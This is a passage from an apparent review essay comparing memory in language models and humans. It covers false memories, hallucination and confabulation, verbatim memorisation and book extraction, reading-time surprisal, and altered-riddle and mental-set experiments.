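| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 29% (1%) | 29% (20%) |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 45% (0%) | 5% (1%) |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 99% (18%) | 60% (56%) |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0% | 72% (0%) | 32% (11%) |

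With only the summary, every model accepted far more lures than unrelated words. The summary seems to preserve the list's topic but not which words were on it. In a separate test with only the summary, the models could almost never retrieve a specific item. Like people, they also mistakenly combined parts of two studied words. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", a model might accept "sunlight". Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% or 5% of words with only one part from the list.

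The division is less clear in the larger models and Falcon-H1-7B, which also accepted many lures with only the cache. Falcon-H1-7B accepted unrelated words nearly as often in that condition, so it was probably biased towards answering yes. Deleting half of a model's working record also puts it in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the errors. But that alone wouldn't explain why the summary-only errors were so concentrated on related words.

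A much simpler system makes the same mistake. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), a program represented each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. It accepted a word as studied if its point was close enough to the points of the studied words. When the cut-off was set to reject every unrelated word, the program accepted 58.3% of the lures. The paper presents this as a close match to the human rate of about 55%, but the human rate is for recall and the program's task was recognition. The rate also varies between systems. In *The Price of Meaning*, one such program accepted 58.3% of lures and another accepted 20.8%.

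These results give Hinton some support. False memories of this kind don't require a brain, and a system that stores the meaning of a list without its exact words will tend to produce them. The results also weaken the opposite argument, that models must think differently because they reject the lures. A person who could still see the list would also reject "sleep".

### Interference between similar facts

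Keeping the text in context doesn't prevent every memory error. Cao and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 facts linking a person with a place, like "The doctor is in the park," then tested it on real pairs and on false ones made by recombining the same people and places. The model was right 99.1% of the time when each person and place appeared in one fact, and 91.5% of the time when each appeared in two. Psychologists call this drop the fan effect, after the number of facts that fan out from each item.

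In a larger version, Cao and colleagues used invented names for objects and places and let each appear in up to 20 facts. From the lowest number of facts per name to the highest, GPT-4.1's acceptance of real pairs went from 97% to 99%, while its acceptance of false pairs rose from 17% to 53%. People show a similar rise in false acceptances over a smaller range of facts. In a 1983 study by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, false acceptances went from 9% to 22% as the number of facts per item rose from one to four, with no consistent drop in acceptance of real pairs. In a 1977 study by Wayne Wickelgren and Albert Corbett, people also began to miss real pairs.

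Theories of human memory make different predictions about this experiment, so it can test which theory fits the model as well as show another similarity with people. In ACT-R, a well-known theory, each extra association weakens the link to the facts a person has studied, so the evidence for real pairs should fall. In "global matching" theories, a pair feels familiar if its parts match many studied facts, so the evidence for false pairs should rise. Cao and colleagues measured the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to "old" and "new", and these fitted global matching. On average, the evidence for false pairs rose to the tipping point between "new" and "old", while the evidence for real pairs rose slightly.

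That is useful evidence about what GPT-4.1 was doing, but Cao and colleagues asked all 1,960 questions in one growing conversation, and false acceptances rose from 13% near the start to 65% near the end. People's performance may also drift during a test, but no one in the human studies had to answer that many questions.

People who recall a list usually do best on the first and last words. Cao and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-4.1, but this result is weaker than it looks. The model recognised every word, so its scores couldn't vary with position. The study also tested recognition, where position affects people's scores less than it does in recall.

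The other result is that longer lists made GPT-4.1 less accurate. Cao and colleagues count this as a similarity with people, but by their own standard it is a difference. They explain that list length has little or no effect in careful experiments on human recognition, and that a decline in a model would therefore be a difference from people.

### Facts stored in the weights

All of these tests are seriously limited because they concern words that a model has just read, whereas most invented facts, like Henrietta the chicken, come from the weights, where the model has no text to check. The results from the summary-only models suggest that false memories should be common when a model relies on its weights, but they don't prove it, because a summary of a short list stores information differently from weights shaped by trillions of words.

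A better experiment would train a model on word lists, remove the lists and then ask about the lures. Guo and Li's experiment was similar but used random strings, which have no meaning, so it couldn't show whether models are especially likely to mistake related words for words on the lists.

*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a blog post by shubhamg, gives a suggestive example of a false memory from the weights. He describes asking Claude Opus 4.8 about an episode of *Seinfeld*. The model told a user who remembered the plot correctly that he was wrong. It replaced the main character with one who seemed to fit the plot better, and it invented a girlfriend named Gwen. The character swap resembles the errors of Bartlett's readers and John Dean, but Gwen is more like Henrietta. This is weak evidence, since the blogger admits that his grading program fabricated results about ten times.

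### Answers invented on request

Marcus argued that people rarely make things up wholesale. One way to study such inventions is to ask someone for them. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) collected 212 questions in nine areas, including medicine, finance, law and programming, and prepared a correct answer to each from authoritative sources. A person with no expertise then answered the questions from memory, writing down whatever came to mind.

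The invented answers were fluent and often specific. When asked about the Roth IRA, a type of American retirement account, the person made up a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payments from the age of 65. The person answered a question about the gene-editing tool CRISPR by talking about correcting the way proteins fold. They explained GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows with matching values, as a way of splitting a query between machines. All three answers use the right kind of vocabulary, and someone who didn't know the subject could easily believe them.

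Marín compared these answers with two sets written by models. For the first, he told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions. The second was a sample of 500 items from HaluEval, a standard collection of false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. He used four programs that convert the meaning of a text into a point in space, and checked how often the correct answer lay closer to the question than the false one did, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

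| Who wrote the false answers | Correct answer closer to the question | Similarity to the correct answer (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| A person, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on request | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| ChatGPT, in HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |

By this measure, the person's inventions were about as hard to detect as Claude's and much harder to detect than those in HaluEval. For the person's answers, the method succeeded 88% of the time on questions about how the world works, but only 57% of the time in technical areas where answers follow a fixed template.

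So a person can invent facts as convincingly as a model, at least when asked to. The study doesn't show that people do this unprompted. It also had only one human participant, and its design doesn't establish whether she believed her answers, as a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome would, or was guessing.

The comparison with models has a similar weakness. Marín criticises HaluEval because its falsehoods were produced on instruction and may carry traces of it, but he obtained Claude's answers in the same way. Claude could also probably have answered many of the questions correctly, and it could have produced false answers by changing a detail or two. That would explain why its answers were closer to the truth than the person's. A fairer comparison would use questions that neither the person nor the model could answer, and would record the errors the model made without being asked to invent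 anything.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Some false answers from the weights don't involve a missing fact. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. De Boer and colleagues mention that language models make the same mistake, and count it as confabulation. But the people who answer "two" have no gap in memory, so it makes more sense to distinguish semantic illusions from confabulation.

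Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test that does so. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in other words, with different instructions and different settings for how the model picks words. If any version gets the right answer, they label the error a semantic illusion, because the model had the knowledge and didn't use it. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they label it a confabulation, because the model lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it. Other researchers use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which a method called semantic entropy is designed to detect. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would fit both definitions if no rewording produced the right date.

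Kim and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked general-knowledge questions without supplying documents, so the models had to answer from their weights. Of the wrong first answers, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2% of cases, the models never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at least once.

The labels also predicted which errors researchers could fix. Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Supplying outside information worked better on confabulations, though it corrected only about 20% of them. This pattern would be expected if the labels mark a real difference, and the methods did not use the rewordings that Kim and colleagues had used to assign the labels.

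However, the figure of 62% is probably too high. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one rewording of the question correctly, and for a typical illusion it answered only about 13–17% of the rewordings correctly. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, especially for questions with few plausible answers. A model that guesses between two football teams will soon name the right one, even with no relevant knowledge.

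Even so, many of these errors seem to be ones that healthy people make every day. The confabulations are harder to reconcile with the view that models resemble people, because a healthy person who doesn't know a fact can usually say so. Kim and colleagues therefore invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of errors with some expression of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%.

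A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome believes what he says, so an error that a model drops when simply invited to express doubt looks less like his and more like a student's bluff in an exam. But one expression of doubt in any version of the question was enough to change the label, and the models may often have kept giving confident wrong answers to the other versions. The instruction may also have made them more hesitant about everything, including facts they could recall. Kim and colleagues can't rule this out, because they labelled only the questions that the models had first got wrong.

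## Extraction and reading studies: what models store word for word

Language models sometimes reproduce long stretches of their training text exactly or almost exactly, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. Few people could do this, so it seems a better reason than hallucination to think that models and people differ.

### The prefix test

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the first part of a passage from its training data, the prefix, and checking whether it produces the rest, the suffix. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave an early definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string is extractable with k tokens (words or word fragments) of context if it directly follows some k-token prefix in the training data, and the model reproduces it exactly when given that prefix and always picking the most likely next token. If the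 training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and a model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models, which had up to 6 billion parameters, the start of passages from their training data and tested whether they could reproduce the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. Models were also more likely to complete passages that appeared more often in the training data. Longer prefixes helped too, with the largest model completing 33% of passages from 50-token prefixes and 65% from 450-token ones. These figures are high because the sample favoured heavily repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the share for the training data as a whole was at least 1%.

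The effect of prefix length means that a model can store a passage and still fail to produce it from a weak cue. People have the same trouble with songs, and may need the second verse to recall the third. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that models recall the beginnings of repeated passages much better than the rest, as people often do with poems.

Repeated passages may also be simpler than others, so Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages into the training data a randomly chosen number of times, from zero to 256. Their model with 8 billion parameters memorised passages after fewer repetitions than the one with 1 billion, and the same number of repetitions had less effect in a larger body of training text. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

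Tests that require an exact match can overestimate or underestimate memorisation. They underestimate it when they miss copies with trivial changes, such as an extra space after a dash. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data. The standard test found 0.61% of them extractable. The figure rose to 2.57% when they allowed up to five token edits and counted continuations the model would produce at least once in a thousand tries.

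A model may also produce a short match by guessing well. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the same model's training data with passages from entries written later, which the model can't have memorised. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

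### Whole books

These low average rates include some extreme cases. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, and at each step calculated the probability that the model would continue 50 tokens of the book with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so even if a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of producing all 50 would be only about 0.5%.

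The table gives the share of two novels that lies within such suffixes, at three levels of probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
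| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program had to supply the next heading. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among commercial chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77% of the same novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70%.

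*Harry Potter* is far from typical. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained these books, and most of the 200 books were barely memorised. Fame probably matters because people often quote and copy famous books. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data equally often, the models memorised them about equally well.

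Much of what a model has memorised would also never appear in its output. Cooper and colleagues tested how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B had memorised by comparing it with a later book by the same author. For 68.5% of the older novel, the model gave the exact text a higher probability than it gave to any original prose in the newer one, which is good evidence of memorisation. But only 12.3% of the novel was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, and the most weakly memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹. The closest human parallel may be recognising a line without ever being able to recite it.

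### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training small models on random strings. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised some of it. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. They measured how much a model had stored by calculating how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with access to the trained model. As they added strings, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

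Other experiments give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for random labels. Across all these studies, the highest figure is more than four times the lowest, so "bits per parameter" depends on the material and the training as well as on the network.

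By any of these figures, a large model cannot store all of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes, although the random-string experiments used models with at most 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues put the training text of a recent Llama model at about 7 terabytes. When they trained models on large amounts of text without repeats, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

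Published estimates of human capacity differ far more. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used measurements of how much people retain of what they read and see to estimate that an adult stores roughly a billion bits. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses, the connections between brain cells, in rats and found about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each synapse to store 4.7 bits. At that rate, a human brain with 100 trillion synapses, a common estimate, would store 470 trillion bits.

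Landauer counted what people could show they had learned, while the synapse figure is a count of physical states, whether or not they hold memories. A model storing 14 billion bits has 14 times a person's memory by Landauer's estimate, but less than 1/30,000 of it by the synapse figure. Neither ratio is reliable, since nobody has measured people and models in the same way.

### Wording and gist in people

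A fairer comparison would give people and models the same passage and the same number of exposures, then test both with the same prefix after a delay. No study described here has done this, but experiments give a good idea of how people would perform.

People usually forget the wording of a text long before they forget its gist. In a 1967 experiment by Jacqueline Sachs, people listened to passages and then judged whether a test sentence exactly matched one they had heard. When tested right after the original sentence, they noticed most changes. After about 80 more syllables, less than half a minute of speech, they still noticed changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes that affected only the wording.

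People can remember exact wording if they rehearse it. John Basinger began learning *Paradise Lost* at 58 and took about nine years to memorise its more than 10,000 lines. When he was in his seventies, psychologists gave him the equivalent of a prefix test, reading him two lines and asking for the next ten. He got most of them right.

Training resembles Basinger's practice more than ordinary reading. It rewards predicting the exact next word every time a passage appears, whereas a person reading a novel has no reason to learn which synonym the author chose. Some of the difference in verbatim memory may therefore come from the task. Models can also learn content apart from its wording. Wei and colleagues trained one model on many paraphrases of invented biographies and another on exact copies. The model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from a name alone, at least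 when the biographies appeared often.

### Predictable words and reading times

Reading experiments can compare the effects of memory without asking anyone to recite. People read predictable words faster, and a language model provides a measure of predictability called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers record how long people's eyes rest on each word, or how long they wait before pressing a key to reveal the next one. They predict these times from basic properties such as word length, then check how much the prediction improves when they add surprisal. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reviews this work. Surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages. In over 2.2 million measurements from English readers, each extra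 bit of surprisal added about the same amount of reading time.

Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but then the relationship reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading data. Within each family, the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal matched the reading times. The larger models predicted reading times that were too short for names and too long for grammatical words such as conjunctions.

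### Oh and Linzen's explanation

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that newer models are bad at predicting how people read because they predict words too well. They attribute this to two kinds of superhuman memory.

The first advantage is in long-term memory. Anyone who knows where Elvis Presley was born will expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers never learned this or have forgotten it. A model can probably predict the word, because its training text is enormous and full of facts. A typical English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. Models also retain more of the text they are exposed to than people do, sometimes after only a few exposures. Oh and Linzen expect the same advantage with idioms and with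 famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence.

The second is short-term. A transformer's record of its context doesn't fade, so it can easily predict a name that last appeared hundreds of pages earlier in a Russian novel with a huge cast. The clearest evidence comes from texts that repeat a passage. On the second occurrence, models give each word a probability close to one, but people speed up much less than they would if they remembered the exact words. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) found that surprisal fell almost to zero on repeated reading and no longer predicted reading times.

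Oh and Linzen suspect that the same strong memory lets models process difficult grammar more easily than people do. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to tell what ate the malt. They are also more likely than models to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", because "table" interferes with "keys". Most people get stuck on "The old man the boat" until they realise that "man" is the verb, while models predict only mild difficulty.

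The case for long-term memory rests partly on the larger models' errors with names. Models trained on less text also tend to fit reading times better, with the best fit at around two billion tokens. In another study, some training on biology and physics textbooks helped a model predict how readers with that expertise read, but too much made the predictions worse. For short-term memory, several experiments improved the fit by making models favour recent words or by limiting them to a few words. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory.

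Their first remedy is to train models on human amounts of text. Teams in the yearly BabyLM Challenge competition already do this with 100 million words or fewer, although nobody yet knows whether it solves the memory problem. They also propose changing the training objective, which currently gives a model credit only for the exact next word. A reader who doesn't know Elvis's birthplace still expects some plausible city, so a new objective could give partial credit for words with similar meanings. Researchers could also make a trained model "unlearn" facts that most readers don't know.

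For short-term memory, they suggest making earlier words fade or interfere with one another, or returning to recurrent networks, which keep only a fixed-size summary of what they have read. The word-list tests give that idea some support, because hybrid models accepted lures when they had only such a summary.

### Capacity and mechanism

Oh and Linzen's case is stronger for long-term memory than for short-term memory. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that transformers trained with a fading memory of earlier words learned language better than ordinary ones but predicted reading times worse. The short-term account would suggest that fading memory should improve those predictions. The poorer fit did not come from predicting rare words too well, and excessive training data can't explain it either, because the models trained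 on human-scale amounts of text.

The mismatch may also depend on which layer of a model researchers examine. A model processes each word through a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction at each one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports that predictions from the inner layers of larger models fit human data as well as or better than those from the final layer, the only one most earlier studies had used. *The Depth of a Prediction* objects that this analysis chose the best layer for each dataset and then measured the fit on the same data. With so many layers to choose from, some would fit well by luck. Still, *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) recounts a systematic pattern across layers, in which quick human responses, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, matched earlier layers and slower ones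 matched later layers.

Even if superhuman memory explains the whole mismatch, models and people could still predict words in the same way. An Elvis fan reads "Tupelo" faster than someone who has never heard of the place, but that doesn't mean they have different kinds of mind. Giving a model less knowledge, or testing readers who have more, would show how much of the mismatch comes from differences in knowledge. Oh and Linzen propose testing this by having people read sentences about real people and places and then answer a questionnaire about what they already knew.

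The difference in short-term memory is harder to explain by capacity alone. Models look up earlier words in an exact record, which seems to be a different way of remembering from rebuilding a text from its gist, as people do. A larger human memory would not necessarily work like a model's. There may still be some overlap. Sutton, in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, describes work by Richard Lewis, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, who studies how transformers retrieve earlier words while processing a sentence. The retrieval patterns predict how long people's eyes stay on each word, although nobody trained the models to do this. Sutton gives no figures, so it's unclear how close the match is.

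Sentences like "The old man the boat" could help separate the two explanations. Oh and Linzen suggest that models avoid difficulty because they have enough memory to hold several readings at once. But people may also reinterpret the sentence after their first reading fails, which would take time that no measure of word predictability captures. If so, weakening a model's memory would not be enough to make it match human readers.

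## Altered-problem experiments: recalled solutions in models and in people

A model that has memorised a riddle's wording has probably memorised its answer too, so solving the riddle is no evidence that the model worked it out. Researchers therefore change familiar problems slightly to make the well-known answer wrong. A solver who relies on memory will then give the old answer instead of the one that fits the new version. The surgeon riddle that people tried on chatbots in 2024 was altered in this way.

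In another old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to solve, because Monday comes three days after Friday. Anyone who still mentions the horse is remembering the original riddle and hasn't taken in the change.

### Real riddles and altered ones

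Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 pairs like this, including one about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and stays one night. They took real riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One real riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks, and the answer is a piano. The altered version asks what has keys and can open locks, so a correct answer is anyone carrying keys. In another riddle, six people each take one of the six eggs in a basket, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

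Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. At Princeton University, 100 people each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the real ones.

The scoring was generous, so the models didn't lose marks just for being fanciful. For example, saying that the horse's name was Sunday and that the cowboy left on a Monday would have counted as a correct answer to the altered cowboy question. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. People's mistakes on the real riddles were more mixed, and 57.6% came from taking the question literally.

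Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose a strategy based on what a problem requires, whereas models rely on how it looks. People looked for a trick in 63.3% of the real riddles and 11.6% of the altered ones. The models' rate fell less, from 82.7% to 49.7%. People read the same altered questions as the models and mostly answered them literally, even though some suggest a catch, such as the one asking how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board.

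A bigger problem with the comparison is that the people didn't know the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues left out any answer from a person who had met the riddle before, and this removed only eight of 600 answers. The models had probably met many of the riddles in training, so remembered answers could mislead them on the altered versions, but could mislead almost none of the people. It would be fairer to teach people the original riddles, wait a week and then give them the altered ones.

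### What the models had memorised

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle's words and asked it to complete the rest word for word. Shorter openings often didn't identify the riddle, while longer ones left little to complete except a stock question like "How is that possible?" All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth" (the answer is an echo) almost word for word, but none could complete certain other riddles.

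| Model | Real riddles completed almost word for word | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
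| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely the model reproduced the riddle raised the odds of a correct answer by 43% on the original and lowered them by 24% on the altered version. The analysis controlled for differences in riddle difficulty and overall model ability.

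This is the strongest evidence in the study, because if the altered riddles were merely confusing, it shouldn't matter how well a model knew the originals. But reproducing a riddle's wording is only a rough sign of knowing its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the real riddles but could reproduce fewer than half of them, so it must have known many answers without the exact wording or worked them out.

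Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it solved 86% of the altered ones, slightly more than people did. It looked for a trick in about 98% of the real riddles and only 3% of the altered ones. By the study's measure of flexibility, it adapted better than the people did, so memorising a riddle doesn't necessarily make a model misapply the answer.

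Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a chain of steps before it answers. They switched this feature off for Qwen3.5 because its answers kept timing out, and they report changing no other settings. However, Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* says that Gemini 3 models use extended reasoning by default. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have been reasoning before it answered, which would help explain its success. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons by default and solved only 47% of the altered riddles.

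### Earlier tests and the effect of reasoning

Well before the riddle study, researchers were testing whether familiar patterns mislead models. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort 16 clues into four groups of four and many clues are false leads. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, who look like a group of historical figures but belong to three different groups. GPT-4 did much worse than the show's contestants, and giving it more solved examples didn't help.

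In 2024 the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave altered visual problems to models that can process images. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In Ullman's version the lines really did differ in length, but the models still labelled it an illusion.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025). In one of the original puzzles, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle, and each walks along an edge in a random direction. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all three ants go clockwise and can't collide, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4.

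The models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly but did far worse on the variants. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did best with 59.7%, while the company's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, got 29.5%. The gaps were smaller for Google and Anthropic. Google's model labelled "thinking" scored 58.4%, against 48.3% for the one labelled "non-thinking", and Anthropic's scored 54.4% and 46.3%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared two different models from each company, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Reasoning also didn't always help. Anthropic's thinking model solved 37 variants that its non-thinking model missed, but missed 25 that the non-thinking model solved.

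Some of the variants are also poor questions. In the ant puzzle, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and one model's explanation treated this as picking a direction at random, which is a reasonable reading of an odd sentence. In another variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. This is a new trick, so a solver who takes the question literally will fail. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that people do much better than models on the variants, but the human data they report come from three people who marked the models' answers, not from people solving the puzzles.

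Five small open models scored between five and ten percentage points higher when a longer prompt instructed them to read the problem twice, check every step and use no memorised solutions. This suggests that remembered answers sometimes kept the models from using an ability they had, but most of the failures remained.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, changed the rules of mathematics instead of the details of a puzzle. They tested two small Qwen2.5 models that they had trained on competition mathematics. The larger one got 74.8% of ordinary problems right and 41.2% of the problems with altered rules, while the smaller one fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example, they told the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20, not 14. The model ignored the new rule and used the one it had learned.

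Chen and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows and doesn't reason. That conclusion is too strong, because an answer counted as correct only if the model had applied the new rule, and the larger model did so in two cases out of five. No people took the test. Most adults who spent an hour solving problems in which they had to add before multiplying would probably slip back into the usual order now and then, though perhaps not in more than half of the problems.

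These models are all old. PHANTOM RECALL used versions released no later than May 2025, and Chen and colleagues' models were small even then. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of a set of altered riddles, which suggests that newer reasoning models can largely avoid the problem, at least with short questions. But that is one model on one test, and GPT-5.4, which is also newer than the PHANTOM RECALL models, solved only 43% of the same riddles.

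### Mental set in people

People misapply remembered solutions too. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. Luchins gave people several problems in a row that this method solved.

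Then he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, with a target of 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it's much easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Most people with practice still used the practised method, while people without it usually found the short one. In a later problem the jars held 28, 76 and 3 units and the target was 25. The practised method gives 42, but 28 − 3 works. Many of the practised group couldn't solve this problem.

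That last problem is very close to an altered riddle, because it looks like the earlier ones but the remembered method fails and the right answer is easier than the remembered one. Psychologists call the effect mental set, or *Einstellung*. Luchins also tried a warning, much as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did. He had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the critical problems, which helped some but not all of them.

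Luchins's participants had learned their method a few minutes earlier, whereas a model learned its riddles in training. A closer human parallel comes from chess, where knowledge built up over years can keep players from seeing a better solution. In a 2008 study by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, strong players who spotted a familiar way to force checkmate in five moves missed an unfamiliar one that took only three. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar solution.

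In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in three models from 2024. They tested whether models that had seen sums with no shortcut would then miss the shortcut in sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel out and leave 5 + 9. The results are too weak to settle this, because there were only six sums of each type and the published answers to three of the twelve are wrong. For 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, the paper gives 11, but the answer is 14. If Haq and colleagues marked the models against those answers, GPT-4o's best scores, recorded as four and five out of six, were perfect.

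### Belief bias and the Wason task

In mental set, people carry a method over from one problem to the next. The subject of a problem can also affect reasoning, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, people accept the argument about roses and flowers because its conclusion is true. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They also rejected many valid arguments because they didn't believe the conclusion.

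Peter Wason's selection task shows the same thing with a rule. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, K, 3 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and without a 3 would break the rule. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right, and many choose D and 3.

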